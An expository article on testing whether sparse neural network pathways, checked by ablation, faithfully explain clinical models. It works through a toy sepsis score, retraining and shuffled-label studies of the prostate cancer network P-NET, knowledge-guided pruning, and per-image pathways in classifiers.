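# Testing whether sparse network pathways let clinicians audit a model's reasoning

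## What a sparse pathway is and how ablation tests it

In a sparse neural network, most of the connections between units have a weight of zero, so each unit takes input from only a few others. Researchers build such networks, or prune larger ones, partly in the hope that a person can follow the connections that remain. A clinician who can trace the few pathways from a patient's data to a prediction might notice when the model has reached its answer for a bad reason, and overrule it. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) argues for designing clinical models with such checks in mind, because an opaque model can be accurate while relying on spurious correlations that nobody detects until they cause errors in practice.

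The hope is justified only if the surviving routes match the computation that produces the prediction and clinicians can use them to find mistakes. Researchers can test the match with ablation, a method developed largely on language models, in which they switch off parts of the network and see what changes. Ablation is simple to run but easy to misread, as a model with just three inputs shows.

### A small risk model

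Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model works from three facts about a patient, each recorded as 0 (no) or 1 (yes): *a*, raised lactate, a blood marker of tissues short of oxygen; *b*, low blood pressure; and *c*, a running vasopressor, which is a drug that raises blood pressure. It computes

y = 2a + 3b − 3c

and sounds an alarm when y is 1.5 or more.

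In neural network terms, *a*, *b*, *c* and *y* are nodes, units that each compute a value from earlier units. Node *a*, for example, turns the laboratory's lactate reading into 0 or 1. A node's value for a given patient is its activation. The numbers 2, 3 and −3 are weights, one on each connection between two nodes, and a weight of zero means no connection. If the record also includes the patient's temperature but gives it a weight of zero, temperature cannot affect the score. Real networks have many layers of nodes between the data and the output, usually with a nonlinear step at each node, and nobody can work out their behaviour from the weights as we can here.

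A pathway is the set of nodes and connections that someone keeps to explain how the model reaches its decision. One candidate for the sepsis model is {a}, which means that the alarm sounds when lactate is raised.

### Where pathways come from

Designers can use prior knowledge to fix the wiring before training. In a model that takes genes as input, they might allow a connection only where biologists have already recorded that a gene belongs to a biological pathway, a known group of interacting genes. Bektaş and Gönen describe a related model, not a neural network, that predicts tumour volume from gene activity by comparing patients separately on each biological pathway and learning which comparisons matter. Fixing the wiring this way gives every node a name in advance, but the name indicates only which inputs the node may use. Testing is still needed to find out what the node has learned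 to compute from them.

Training can also produce sparsity. The Lasso, a standard method in medical statistics, adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives many to exactly zero and can leave a survival model with only a few prognostic factors. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took sparsity much further in language models trained on computer code. They kept only the largest weights after each training step until, in the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 remained. Researchers can also prune a network after training, removing weights or nodes while trying to preserve its output.

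A circuit is a pathway that researchers find by searching a trained network for the few nodes that can carry out one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched GPT-2 small, an early general-purpose language model, for the attention heads (units that move information between words) that it uses to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Gao and colleagues combined the approaches by training sparse models and then searching them for circuits, which they did by learning an on-off switch for every node.

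These methods work best when each node has a clear meaning, and often it does not. One neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, apparently because networks pack more concepts into their activations than they have nodes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active "features" out of many, each hoped to stand for one concept. The pathway then runs through features instead of neurons, but it describes the reconstruction rather than the model itself. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a related kind of feature network on a toy logic model whose true steps were known, and found that it could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour. Autoencoders may also be less necessary than researchers once assumed, since *Language Model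 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons of language models gave as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoder features did.

### What "off" means

Ablating a node means replacing its activation and running the rest of the network as before. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of inputs. Resampling ablation uses its value on another input, usually one picked at random.

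The choice of replacement value matters even in the sepsis model. All three methods cut the link between a patient's lactate and that patient's alarm, but they affect the alarm differently. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients have raised lactate. Zero ablation of *a* removes its contribution to the score. Mean ablation fixes *a* at 0.8, which adds 1.6 to every score, so if *b* and *c* are both 0, the alarm sounds even for patients with normal lactate. Resampling makes the alarm depend on another patient's lactate.

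*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the usual objections to zero ablation, which are that the zero point is arbitrary and that zeroing can push a network far from its normal activations. Mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant. Chan and colleagues (2022), in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, also object to mean ablation and prefer resampling. An average may be a value that no input ever produces (lactate in the sepsis model is never 0.8), and freezing a node removes variation that the rest of the model may depend on. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation but acknowledge that it is the weaker test. In their early experiments, it was much harder for circuits to keep working when node values were replaced with the full range of observed values.

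Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the three kinds of ablation on one scale. They take pairs of inputs with opposite answers and measure how much of the difference between the two a node still carries. A node scores +1 at its normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at its value on the opposite input. Where zero and mean ablation fall on this scale depends on the data, so two laboratories that both report having "removed" a node may have removed different amounts. The kind of ablation can greatly change the result. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for one task in two language models, found by swapping in activations from altered prompts, scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while a circuit for the same task in a third model scored 0.92. None of these models was medical, but a claim that a clinical pathway survives ablation is likewise incomplete without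 stating the kind of ablation used.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A pathway is sufficient if it reproduces the model's decision on its own, with everything else ablated. It is necessary if ablating it, with everything else intact, destroys the decision. (Usage varies. Wang and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues after them, call the first property "faithfulness", a word that has a wider meaning below.)

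It is hard to show that a small pathway is sufficient, because the test ablates nearly the whole model, which then runs under conditions it never meets in use. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that the size of this disturbance depends on which nodes are kept, for reasons unrelated to whether they form the circuit, and concludes that nobody can certify a set as sufficient by enlarging it until it works. A pathway can also perform better than the full model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a kept set of 189 attention heads favoured the right answer by a margin of 0.89 on one kind of label, compared with 0.55 for the intact language model. Presumably the ablation had removed something that held the answer back in the full model. This would be a problem for a clinician auditing the model, because a pathway that is more accurate than its model leaves out some of the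 reasons for the model's errors.

Necessity needs a control. Removing any large piece of a network does damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and makeup:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Across six tasks and five language models, most circuits built from whole attention heads and processing blocks passed the ablation test. Li and Subramani then removed the circuits of *other* tasks, and accuracy on the original task fell by nearly as much. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Much of what they removed was common to all the tasks. A similar check on a medical model that predicts several conditions would ablate its pneumonia pathway and test whether its sepsis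 predictions also get worse.

A pathway can fail the test of necessity even though the model uses it constantly. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the heads that copy the right name into the answer, GPT-2 small's preference for that name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. They suspected that training had produced backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues propose another explanation, with evidence from five language models. They argue that some components always oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition, which would make the model appear to repair itself.

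### A pathway that passes and is wrong

Components that oppose each other cause a worse problem when they lie outside the pathway. If staff at the hospital where the sepsis model is tested start a vasopressor for every patient with low blood pressure and for nobody else, then *b* always equals *c*, the terms 3b and −3c cancel, and the score is 2a. The table lists all eight possible kinds of patient, but this hospital sees only the first four.

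| a (lactate) | b (low pressure) | c (vasopressor) | Model's score | Score from {a} alone | Seen in the test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | no |

The pathway {a} is sufficient because it agrees with the model on every patient in the building when *b* and *c* are set to zero. Mean ablation, which replaces *b* and *c* with their averages, gives the same result because the averages are equal and still cancel. The pathway is also necessary, because no alarm goes off when *a* is set to zero. A developer could honestly report that the pathway is both sufficient and necessary.

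For a patient whose blood pressure has just dropped, with normal lactate and no vasopressor yet, the model scores 3 and sounds the alarm, but the pathway gives 0 and predicts no alarm. The opposite error is more dangerous. When a patient has raised lactate but a vasopressor has already restored their blood pressure, the model scores −1 and stays silent, while the pathway predicts an alarm. Testing on more patients from the same hospital would not have revealed these errors. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* notes that two computations that agree on every test input may behave very differently on inputs from elsewhere. Hospitals do differ in this way, and Bektaş and Gönen give the example of a sepsis model that might not replicate at a second institution.

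Ablating *b* by itself exposes the omission. A patient with a = b = c = 1 scores 2. Setting *b* to zero and leaving the rest alone lowers the score to −1 and stops the alarm. If {a} were the whole account, the score would not have changed. Similarly, ablating *c* alone on a patient with normal lactate, low pressure and a vasopressor raises the score from 0 to 3, which shows that {a} omits *c* as well.

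These ablations create a patient the hospital has never seen. The model's response still matters here because the combination is absent only due to the staff's prescribing habit, and another ward may have other habits. In general, a model's response to impossible inputs is of no interest. Deciding whether a combination is impossible or merely absent takes clinical knowledge that cannot be obtained from the network.

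Whether resampling detects the omission depends on whether the nodes that an account leaves out all take their values from one other input or from several, a choice that Chan and colleagues discuss. If *b* and *c* come from the same donor patient, they still cancel and {a} passes. With separate donors, they don't always cancel. If a fifth of patients have low pressure and a vasopressor, the score rises by 3 in 16 per cent of draws and falls by 3 in another 16 per cent. The *average* score stays the same, so the comparison has to be made patient by patient. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports the same kind of failure in small artificial computations, where a false account did better on some inputs and worse on others, and the differences averaged out.

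Wang and colleagues saw that sufficiency alone could miss backup components, so they proposed a further criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. The pathway {a} passes that too. Its only subsets are the empty set and {a} itself, and in the test hospital the circuit and the model match in both cases, because the criterion always keeps or removes *b* and *c* together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, that ablating the supposedly unimportant parts in *any combination* should leave the output unchanged. Parts that can be removed together but not singly then count as important. The sepsis pathway fails this test because {a, b} does not compute what {a} computes.

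The rule also excludes explanations that use a separate formula for each patient in the training data, tuned to give the right score. Such a collection would reproduce the model's scores perfectly for those patients but reveal nothing about how the model works.

This test can require too much computation, because the number of combinations grows from four with two ignored nodes to more than a billion with thirty. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore sample combinations at random and also search for the most damaging ones. On their own test case, a small language model with 67 million parameters, the account held up moderately well against 20 steps of that search but failed at 320, as the divergence from the model's original output rose from 0.83 to 40.2. They add that perfect robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, because an intensive search can exploit random noise in parts that hardly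 matter. How much robustness is enough remains an open question, both for their model and for clinical models.

The same problem has appeared in a real language model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) searched a sparse language model for the circuit that chooses between "him" and "her", using only sentences that named one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model mostly got those sentences right.

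### Faithful, plausible, auditable

An account is faithful if it matches the full model's computation, and plausible if it looks right to an expert. Jacovi and Goldberg made this distinction in 2020. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also takes from them the points that either property can occur without the other and that faithfulness comes in degrees.

In the sepsis model, the explanation "the alarm sounds when lactate is raised" is plausible because lactate is a textbook warning sign, but it is unfaithful, even though it is sufficient and necessary in the test hospital. The full formula is faithful but much less plausible, because its −3c term counts a vasopressor as a sign of lower risk, when a patient who needs one is usually sicker. An intensive-care doctor would want to see that term, and the simpler pathway omits it. *LExT* (2025) scored plausibility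 and faithfulness separately for explanations that language models wrote on medical question sets, and found cases in which a model seemed to produce what readers expect instead of a record of its reasoning.

In a large model, nobody can check an explanation against the true computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies for faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. Ablation is one of these proxies, and it is most useful when it could have refuted the explanation. Ablating *b* alone could have done this, but removing *b* and *c* together could not.

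An auditable account lets a clinician tell, case by case, when the model's reasons are wrong. Faithfulness is most of what this requires, but it isn't enough, since a printout of every weight in a large network is perfectly faithful and no clinician could use it. For a patient in shock who is on a vasopressor and has normal lactate, the model outputs 0 and raises no alarm. A doctor who sees only {a} may well disagree, but will attribute the missing alarm to the lactate result and perhaps order another test. A doctor who sees all three terms can find the actual fault, which is that the drug has cancelled out the low pressure, and will know to distrust the model for the next patient on a vasopressor too. Ablation cannot establish that doctors would in fact draw that conclusion. Testing that requires giving clinicians a model with known faults and counting how many they find.

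## P-NET: a prostate cancer network wired like known biology

P-NET is a neural network that classifies prostate tumours as primary or metastatic from their genetic changes. Its designers fixed the wiring before training to match known biology, so every inner node is named after a gene or pathway. The name does not show what the node has learned to compute. Since 2023 several groups, including P-NET's developers, have tested how far to trust the names.

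The review *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* notes that networks of this kind go by many labels, including "visible", "knowledge-primed" and "knowledge-guided". *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* traces the idea to models such as DCell, which used yeast cells' genes to predict how fast they grow. P-NET applied the idea to patients. The tests covered the network and its rankings, but none involved showing the rankings to clinicians.

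### From mutations to a ranking of genes

Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, based the network's connections on Reactome, a hand-curated database that arranges biological pathways in a hierarchy. Each gene has one node, which receives three inputs: whether the tumour has a mutation in the gene, extra copies of it (amplification) or missing copies (deletion). The node connects to the narrowly defined pathways that contain the gene, and those connect to broader ones. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), who retested the model in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, count 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways over six layers, one of genes and five of pathways. The original paper reports 3,007 pathways.

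Each layer computes

y = f((M ∗ W)ᵀx + b)

where x holds the activations of the previous layer, W the weights, b a constant for each node, and f is a function that squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. M is a mask with a 1 wherever Reactome records a relationship and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying W by M entry by entry sets every unrecorded connection to zero. About 71,000 weights remain, whereas a fully connected network with the same nodes would have more than 270 million.

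Elmarakeby and colleagues attached a separate predictor to each layer of P-NET and averaged the predictors' outputs to get the final prediction. A gene can therefore affect the prediction directly from the first layer, without passing through any biological pathway node. Someone who traces the route from gene to biological pathway to outcome sees only part of what the gene contributes.

The data came from 1,013 patients, 680 with primary tumours and 333 with metastatic tumours that had stopped responding to hormone-blocking treatment. Elmarakeby and colleagues trained P-NET on 80 per cent of them and split the rest between tuning and testing. P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93, which means it would score a randomly chosen metastatic tumour above a randomly chosen primary one about 93 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. On tumours from two other studies, it correctly classified 73 per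 cent of the primary ones and 80 per cent of the metastatic ones. Patients whose primary tumours P-NET classified as metastatic were more likely to have a recurrence. Some of these apparent errors may therefore be useful warnings, and a doctor who saw a high score on a primary tumour would want to know what had produced it.

To rank the nodes, the team used DeepLIFT, a method that divides a change in a model's output among the nodes of a layer. It compares the output for a patient, t, with the output for a reference input, t₀, and gives each of the n nodes in the layer a share C, so that

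t − t₀ = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

A node's importance is the sum of its shares over all patients in the test set, with any minus sign dropped. Androgen receptor (AR), PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known drivers of prostate cancer, ranked near the top of the gene layer. So did some genes the team had not expected, including MDM4.

This ranking describes the test set as a whole. A node that raised the score for half the patients and lowered it equally for the other half would get an importance of zero, even though it affected every prediction. To audit one prediction, a clinician would need the shares for that patient, which DeepLIFT also computes. The method also doesn't ablate any nodes, so high importance does not show that a node is necessary in the sense of the previous section.

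### Fifty retrainings

Training starts from random weights, and a number called the random seed determines which ones. The seed has no biological meaning. Esser-Skala and Fortelny first reproduced the published P-NET with its original seeds, then retrained it 50 times on the same data with new seeds.

The retrained networks predicted about as well as the original. Many nodes kept similar importance scores, but a significant number did not. For instance, in the fifth and sixth layers, the top node of the published network ranked only second in the retrained ones. Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute the variation to the starting weights. When several inputs carry the same information, training can come to rely on any of them. They ran the same test on DTox, a biologically wired network that predicts drug toxicity, and found much more variation. Correlations between the importance scores of retrained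 DTox networks ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so two networks that differed only in their seed could rank the same nodes in almost opposite order.

This is more damaging to some uses of the scores than to others. A biologist who wants to learn which genes drive metastasis should not rely on one training run, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging over many. For a clinician auditing one installed model the implication is different. Two networks with different seeds may really compute their answers differently, in which case two conflicting rankings could both be faithful. What the clinician cannot do is carry an explanation over from one version to the next. A hospital that retrained the model on new patients would have to produce and check the explanations again, even if accuracy had not moved. (Retraining is not the only source of variation, since separate pruning runs on one trained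 model can also keep different nodes.)

Few developers had looked for the problem. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biologically wired models and found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly.

### What the wiring contributes on its own

Stable scores can also mislead, because the wiring may produce them whatever the data contain. Esser-Skala and Fortelny tested this in two ways.

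First they made every input perfectly predictive by marking every gene as mutated and amplified in each metastatic sample and as normal in each primary sample. No gene then carried more information than another, so if importance scores reflected only the data, nodes in the same layer should have scored alike. Instead, the same nodes scored far higher than others across 50 retrainings.

Suppose that one biological pathway node takes input from 20 genes and another from 2, that every gene is 0 in primary tumours and 1 in metastatic ones, and that every connection has a weight of 0.01. For a metastatic tumour, the first node receives 0.20 and the second 0.02. If both have the same weight on the output, DeepLIFT assigns about ten-elevenths of the change to the first node (ignoring the squeezing function). This score is arithmetically correct, because the first node contributes more to the sum,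 but it doesn't measure whether those 20 genes have more to do with metastasis than the other 2.

P-NET's designers had anticipated part of this. They divided a node's score by its number of direct connections, but only if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that after this adjustment, the scores still correlated strongly with reachability, the number of earlier nodes that feed into a node directly or indirectly. A node with few direct connections can still receive signals from a large part of the network, and dividing by direct connections does not correct for that.

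Their second control kept the real genetic data but randomly assigned the labels "metastatic" and "primary" to patients. The retrained networks scored an AUC close to 0.5 on test patients, no better than chance. Their importance scores were still reproducible across seeds and similar in scale to the originals. Across all layers, the scores from shuffled labels correlated with the original scores at 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the scores from perfectly predictive inputs. A network that could not distinguish the two kinds of tumour would have given an expert a consistent list of named genes and biological pathways to interpret.

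### AR, TP53 and MDM4 after correction

Esser-Skala and Fortelny subtracted the shuffled-label scores from the real ones. AR stayed well above zero, which fits the central role of male hormones in prostate cancer. MDM4, whose protein can block the tumour suppressor made by TP53, also stayed positive. TP53 fell below zero, meaning it scored higher with shuffled labels than with real ones. Its place near the top of the original ranking is therefore not evidence that P-NET had learned a link between TP53 and metastasis.

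TP53's negative value means only that it ranks lower than the baseline would suggest, not that it is irrelevant. Esser-Skala and Fortelny adjusted the two sets of scores to have the same distribution before subtracting, so the differences must sum to zero. Some nodes would therefore be negative even if every node carried real information.

The baseline may also reflect how often genes are mutated, as well as the network's wiring. Every gene node has exactly three inputs, but genes differ in how many biological pathways they belong to and how often tumours alter them. Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, a study from the P-NET group, ran simulations in which a chosen gene had no connection with the outcome. P-NET ranked that gene higher the more often it was mutated. TP53 is often mutated, which may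 account for part of its high score under shuffled labels.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny tested whether the correction made the scores more specific by training P-NET on a second dataset of lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers, with 717 to 1,668 samples of each. The importance scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and at −0.02 to 0.47 after it, so much of the apparent agreement between cancers had come from something other than shared disease processes.

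A working correction would be expected to produce this drop, but random scores would also have brought the correlations close to zero, so the drop doesn't prove that the correction works. Averaging over 51 networks for each cancer makes pure noise a less likely explanation, and AR's survival in the original data is also some evidence against it. Testing the correction on data in which the important genes are known in advance would give stronger evidence.

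### Random wiring of equal sparsity

If the named connections help P-NET predict, scrambling them should make its predictions worse. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tried this on a range of biologically wired models in *Sparsity is All You Need*. They randomly reassigned genes to pathways but kept the total number of connections and the number of genes in each pathway the same. The scrambled networks were as sparse as the originals, but their nodes no longer corresponded to known biology.

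Caranzano and colleagues list 20 models in their review but could not run five of them because code or data were missing, so the comparison covers 15. In 12 of these, they found no significant difference between biological and random wiring. In the other three, the random version did significantly better, though by small margins. For DeepKEGG, which predicts whether a cancer will recur, the average AUC was 0.897 with random wiring and 0.892 with biological wiring.

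Over 20 runs, P-NET's AUC averaged 0.899 with its original wiring, 0.896 with the links between genes and biological pathways scrambled, 0.887 with the links among pathways scrambled, and 0.892 with both scrambled. The AUC typically varied by 0.02 or more between runs, so the comparison could have missed a small real benefit from the original wiring. However, where developers had published settings tuned for the biological version, Caranzano and colleagues used the same settings for the random one, which if anything should have favoured the biological version.

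The random networks also ranked known disease genes highly. Of DeepKEGG's 100 top-ranked features, a disease-gene database links 21 to tumours in the biological version and 20 in the random version. In PINNet, a model for Alzheimer's disease, known Alzheimer's genes scored significantly higher than other genes under both kinds of wiring. Finding known disease genes among the top inputs is therefore not evidence that a network has used the biological pathways built into it.

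This part of the study is narrower than its title suggests, covering only four models and not P-NET. The DeepKEGG comparison does not report how many tumour-linked features one would expect among 100 picked at random. Most importantly, it compares inputs, which keep their names in both the biological and scrambled versions. Biologically wired networks are promising because of the nodes between input and output, but after scrambling, those nodes have no biological meaning to compare. Caranzano and colleagues left PathCNN out of the interpretation test for this reason, since its explanations consist of whole biological pathways. Their results show that P-NET does not need its biological wiring to predict well, but they do not show whether the biologically wired version uses that wiring.

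A network's wiring may also affect which patients get wrong predictions, even when it leaves the AUC unchanged. *Reusability report* (2023), an earlier study that also compared P-NET with randomly sparsified networks, found that each neural architecture made errors on particular patients, and that these errors persisted when the same architecture started from new weights. For an audit, these differences matter more than average accuracy, and the comparison by Caranzano and colleagues was not designed to detect them.

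### The case for P-NET's rankings

P-NET's highest-ranked nodes scored much higher on real data than on the perfectly predictive inputs used as the first control, so Esser-Skala and Fortelny call them reliable. Many lower-ranked nodes scored no higher on real data than on the artificial inputs. A cautious reader could trust only the top few nodes, although some of those looked less reliable in the control with shuffled labels.

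Elmarakeby and colleagues also tested MDM4 in the laboratory. In an earlier screen of 17,255 gene constructs in prostate cancer cells, overproduction of MDM4 was associated with resistance to enzalutamide, a standard drug for advanced disease. When the team disabled the gene in four prostate cancer cell lines, viability fell by roughly 50 to 80 per cent over 12 days. A drug that inhibits MDM4 worked better on cells with an intact TP53 gene than on cells with a mutated one, as expected from the known relationship between the two genes.

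These experiments support MDM4 as a possible drug target, as the team intended, but they are much weaker evidence about the network. Disabling a gene in a cell is a different experiment from ablating a node in a model, and the cells would have died at the same rate whatever P-NET had computed. The team compared MDM4 with a neutral control rather than with genes that P-NET had ranked low, so nobody knows how many low-ranked genes would also have passed the test. Finding MDM4 also didn't require a neural network, since a simple count shows that strong amplification of the gene is more common in resistant tumours than in primary ones.

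The simulations by Miller and colleagues come closer to testing the scores themselves because the right answer was known. Using real prostate tumour data, they split the patients into two groups at random and changed how often a single gene was mutated in one group. P-NET ranked the altered gene first whenever it predicted the groups better than chance, but its rankings were uninformative when its predictions were near chance. Anyone interpreting a P-NET ranking therefore first needs to know how well that network predicts.

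The same study suggests that the rankings are less dependable for combinations of genes. Miller and colleagues also planted signals that lay only in how genes varied together. Strengthening these signals generally improved prediction with 10,000 simulated patients, but generally not with 1,000, which is about the number in P-NET's real training data. Even with 10,000, P-NET recovered fewer of the genes involved when simpler signals were also present. In one setting, the share fell from 0.8 to 0.6. A network trained on 1,013 patients would be most likely to miss this kind of signal, yet biological pathways are supposed to capture how genes work together.

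P-NET's developers have since run a random-wiring control of their own. Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, rebuilt the model and reported a median AUC of 0.91. They describe the sparse networks, including the randomly wired one, as performing about as well as traditional methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. The difference appeared in the inner nodes. Over repeated runs, P-NET gave its biological pathway nodes more consistent importance scores than the random network gave its own nodes, and a few stood out clearly from the rest. Glettig and colleagues take this as a sign that the connections capture relevant biology. (For individual genes, P-NET's top 20 varied more between runs than those of the traditional methods.)

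This is the most direct reply so far to the random-wiring result, but its evidence is consistency, which is weak support. Esser-Skala and Fortelny had already obtained consistent scores from P-NET networks trained on shuffled labels, where there was no biology to capture. Glettig and colleagues report no shuffled-label run, so their consistent scores could come from the wiring rather than the disease. If they drew new random connections for each run, the comparison would be even weaker, because a node wired differently each time has no fixed role for its score to reflect.

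### When agreement with biology counts as evidence

Developers often support a network's explanations by pointing out that they match what biologists already know. Glettig and colleagues, for example, trained P-NET to predict whether cancer cells carry a TP53 mutation. The top nodes included "Transcriptional Regulation by TP53" and "p53-Dependent G1 DNA Damage Response", and the researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned the relevant biology. But the network's designers created those nodes and assigned their names and genes. The paper does not discuss the third-ranked node in the same layer as the DNA damage response, which was "Trafficking of AMPA receptors", a pathway involved in signalling between nerve cells.

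A pruning method called DASH makes it possible to measure how much of the agreement comes from the design. Hossain, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning neural network models for gene regulatory dynamics*, wanted sparse networks that predict how the activity of genes changes over time and also reveal which genes control which. Ordinary pruning removes the connections with the smallest weights. DASH gives each connection a score that also depends on prior knowledge. For a network with one layer it is

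score = (1 − λ) × |weight| + λ × |prior|

where the weight is first rescaled and the prior is the strength of the existing evidence that one gene controls the other. DASH removes the connections with the lowest scores, retrains and repeats. With λ = 0 it ignores the prior, and with λ = 1 it ignores the learned weights. The method extends to two layers with a separate λ for each, and Hossain and colleagues chose the values by testing on held-out data.

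They then compared the surviving connections with laboratory measurements of where regulatory proteins bind to DNA. The agreement figures in the table are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. SparseFlow is a pruning method that uses no prior knowledge. Prediction errors can be compared only within a column.

| | Breast cancer (198 patients) | Yeast cell cycle |
|---|---|---|
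| λ chosen for the two layers | 0.995 and 0.95 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Agreement, SparseFlow | 49.70% | 49.89% |
| Agreement, prior only | 95.67% | 79.23% |
| Agreement, DASH | 95.69% | 88.43% |
| Prediction error, SparseFlow | 7.76 | 5.38 |
| Prediction error, prior only | 7.80 | 5.94 |
| Prediction error, DASH | 7.76 | 5.27 |

On the breast cancer data, DASH's agreement is 95.69 per cent and SparseFlow's is 49.70, but pruning by the prior alone gives 95.67 per cent. Nearly all of DASH's agreement therefore came from the prior, and the patients' data added 0.02 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that DASH relied mainly on prior knowledge here. Yet in slides for a conference talk in December 2024, they headed the column with these percentages "Bio. Interp.", for biological interpretability, and left out the prior-only row.

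SparseFlow's network predicted the breast cancer data exactly as well as DASH's, although it matched the laboratory measurements no better than chance. Good predictions on these data therefore did not show that a network's connections were biologically real. Hossain and colleagues also report that pathways relevant to cancer, such as TP53 activity, appeared only in networks pruned with the prior. They conclude that the prior helps to recover signals in the disease, but the prior could equally have introduced those pathways.

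In yeast, by contrast, DASH beat the prior alone by about 9 percentage points and also predicted better, so the data had corrected the prior in ways that an independent experiment confirmed. In simulations with a known answer, the gain was smaller, from 87.3 to 90.7 per cent. So agreement with known biology can be evidence, but only to the extent that it exceeds what the design would have produced without the data. Subtracting shuffled-label scores from P-NET's scores follows the same reasoning.

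A prior can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that DASH tolerated incomplete and noisy priors but warned that false ones could lead it to a wrong model. Fischer repeats the warning in the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *reshaping artificial intelligence for better performance*. Such an error would be hard to notice in medicine, because an explanation based on a mistaken belief that doctors share would look right to them.

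Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, tested whether training reduces the influence of false connections. Their network, LEMBAS, models how signals travel inside cells. They added 100 random connections to its biological wiring, trained it, and compared the weights on these false connections with those on the recorded ones. They did this 50 times in each of nine conditions, combining three datasets (one artificial, two from immune cells) with three strengths of a penalty on large weights. In seven conditions, the false connections had smaller weights overall. The two exceptions both used the larger immune-cell dataset, and one of them used the penalty strength that gave the best predictions on it, so a developer who tuned for accuracy alone would have chosen a model that did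 not give the false connections smaller weights.

Nordenstorm and colleagues call the test necessary but insufficient for trusting such a network. On the artificial data, where they knew the true weights, networks that suppressed false connections more strongly tended to be closer to the truth, but the correlation was modest (0.38 in magnitude). They also ablated single connections by setting individual weights to zero, and found that removing large weights generally changed the output more than removing small ones. A comparable check on P-NET would ablate a node such as "Transcriptional Regulation by TP53" for one patient at a time and compare the change in the prediction with that from ablating an equally well-connected node with no known link to the disease.

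## Pathways in an image classifier that were inactive before pruning

P-NET has the same wiring for every patient. Researchers have also pruned image classifiers to find a separate pathway for each image, keeping only enough neurons to reproduce the network's output on that image. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) showed that such a pathway can consist largely of neurons that were inactive when the intact network classified the image. The experiments used everyday photographs, not medical scans, but the problem comes from the goal of the pruning, which would be the same for a scan.

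### Two pathways with the same output

Take a trained network Φ and one image x. A mask m has a 1 for each neuron to keep and a 0 for each neuron to remove. Pruning looks for the mask that minimises

L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)), with at most k ones in m

where a holds the activations, ⊙ multiplies them by the mask entry by entry, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. This turns the sufficiency test, with zero ablation, into a search. Nothing in the formula depends on what the kept neurons were doing before the pruning.

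That omission matters because removing some neurons can activate others that were inactive in the intact network. Each neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. An inactive neuron often outputs zero because other neurons send it negative signals, and removing those neurons can raise its sum above zero.

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier has two nodes that read the image: *t*, which responds to text printed by a portable scanner, and *s*, which responds to a shadow in the lung. Two more nodes and the pneumonia score follow from them:

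p = max(0, t − 1), q = max(0, s − t), y = p + q

On an image with t = 3 and s = 2, p is 2, q is 0 and the score is 2, all of it from the printed text. If pruning keeps only s and q, t is set to zero, so p is 0, q rises to 2 and the score is still 2. With a limit of two nodes, {t, p} and {s, q} both reproduce the score exactly, and the objective does not favor either. A radiologist who saw {s, q} would approve a prediction that had nothing to do with the lung.

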